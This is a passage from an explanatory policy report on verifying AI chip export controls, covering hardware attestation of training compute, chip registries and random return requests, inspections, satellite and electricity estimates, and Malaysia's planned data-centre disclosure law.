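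Attestation could give officials some information back without exposing the customer's data. In attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about itself or the software it is running, and someone else checks the signature. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a training run used less than 10^25 FLOP. In principle, the process could work like this:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a small program that counts operations. They calculate its fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
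2. The program runs alongside the training job in a protected part of the hardware, where neither the developer nor the cloud provider can change it.
3. When training ends, the hardware signs a statement with the program's fingerprint and the total number of operations.
4. The regulator checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches.

The regulator would learn the total but not the training data or the code. A similar program could confirm that a customer had only run a finished model, without changing its parameters. This could help with the November rule's exception for recommender systems, which currently depends on what customers tell their suppliers.

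Nvidia's current service only checks whether a chip is genuine and whether its built-in software and settings match Nvidia's records, then returns a pass or a fail. It does not describe the customer's job. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also asks whether protected hardware can reliably prove what data a chip is processing, and how to stop governments or companies from using it for excessive surveillance.

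Existing chips may not be secure enough for checks between rival governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100 appears to have some protection against anyone reinstalling older built-in software, which might have known weaknesses. It considers this protection probably too weak for such checks, so they might have to wait for new chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to fingerprint data as it enters or leaves a cluster. A verifier could later use these fingerprints to check the developer's account of what the cluster did. Others would still have to decide which jobs to allow.

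It also does not cover chips that the developer never declared, and neither does attestation. A signed total can be accurate for one cluster and still leave out half of the training if the other half ran on chips rented elsewhere.

### Registries, returns and inspections

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Officials could compare it with location test results and notice chips that replied from the wrong place or not at all. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that BIS create one. The registry would work best if it included chips that companies resell between foreign countries, but that would require help from those companies and their governments.

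With a registry, BIS could also pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sold a chip to someone in China would struggle to get it back in time. The number of requests needed depends on how many chips are missing:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^number of requests

Random returns detect large diversions much more reliably than small ones. If 10% of a data centre's chips were missing, 30 requests would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, 30 requests would have a 26% chance, and BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance.

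Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a group of 1,056 chips, of which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. But embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Inspectors can instead visit the data centre, but what they see may mislead them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that machines work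 and confirm who is showing them around. A signed reply from each working chip would be harder to fake than a label or serial number.

### Sales records and views from outside

Chips are easiest to count when they are manufactured. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Chips become harder to trace after Nvidia sells them. Some go directly to data centres, but others pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip's paperwork through this network would not be feasible, and that determined smugglers can forge documents.

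The Megaspeed case shows the limits of relying on a chip seller's own count. In late October or early November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's use of its GPUs and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed a few weeks later, and Megaspeed hired a law firm to count the chips again. Nvidia's count may have been correct, but it did not satisfy officials, who also wanted to know who controlled Megaspeed and who its customers were.

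Satellite images can reveal a large data centre without the owner's cooperation. They show its buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, which an analyst can use to estimate how much electricity the site could use. They can't show serial numbers or customers. They are also less useful for small sites, and a cluster at the November rule's limit would fit easily inside an ordinary building.

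Electricity use gives only a rough count. Suppose a data centre draws 10 megawatts and half of that goes to its AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives rated power as 700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 watts for a B200, and notes that neither necessarily draws that much in use. The same meter reading could mean any of the following:

| What the site contains | Number of chips |
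|---|---|
| B200s at full rated power | 5,000 |
| H100s at full rated power | 7,100 |
| H100s averaging 60% of rated power | 11,900 |

An official with only a site's electricity meter reading could not tell whether 10% of the chips were missing, but could notice a much larger gap. If the owner claimed to be running 10,000 H100s and the site drew only two megawatts, the official would have reason to question the claim, although the owner might not have installed the chips yet.

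Outsiders can probably confirm the location of only a small share of the world's AI chips by checking the chips themselves. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which would make up about 0.7% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026 if they were all H100s, or about 1.5% if they were all B200s. The true share for outsiders is lower, because the customer has to provide the location data. Satellite images and company announcements cover many more chips, since the largest data centres are hard to hide, but they can only be used to estimate totals for whole sites, not to locate each chip. The five companies that owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 could locate most of the rest from their own records if a government required it.

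### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government wanted to make data centres disclose what chips they bring into the country. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and how many GPUs they were importing. Tom's Hardware adds that the law would cover power use and the identities of very large customers. Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres to import chips legally, and then smuggled them abroad.

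The government also plans to charge data centres for all the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. The charge is mainly meant to stop companies from holding capacity they don't need, but it would also make it more expensive to keep an empty data centre as cover for smuggling.

The disclosure duty would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expected to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027, after the US deadline of 17 February for existing rentals. It was unclear whether operators would have to report serial numbers or allow inspections. Without serial numbers, an official could check whether the number of chips on site matched the number imported, but could not be sure they were the same chips.

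Malaysia also needs information from the United States. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked Washington for a list of the buyers. American suppliers must now report some shipments to BIS, so BIS could provide part of the list if US law allowed it.

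The ministry knew even less about who rents the chips, and did not yet have details of the data centres' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable, because operators had not had to disclose such information before and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling for another company's servers. They could accurately report their location, electricity use and number of chips on site without knowing who was using the chips.
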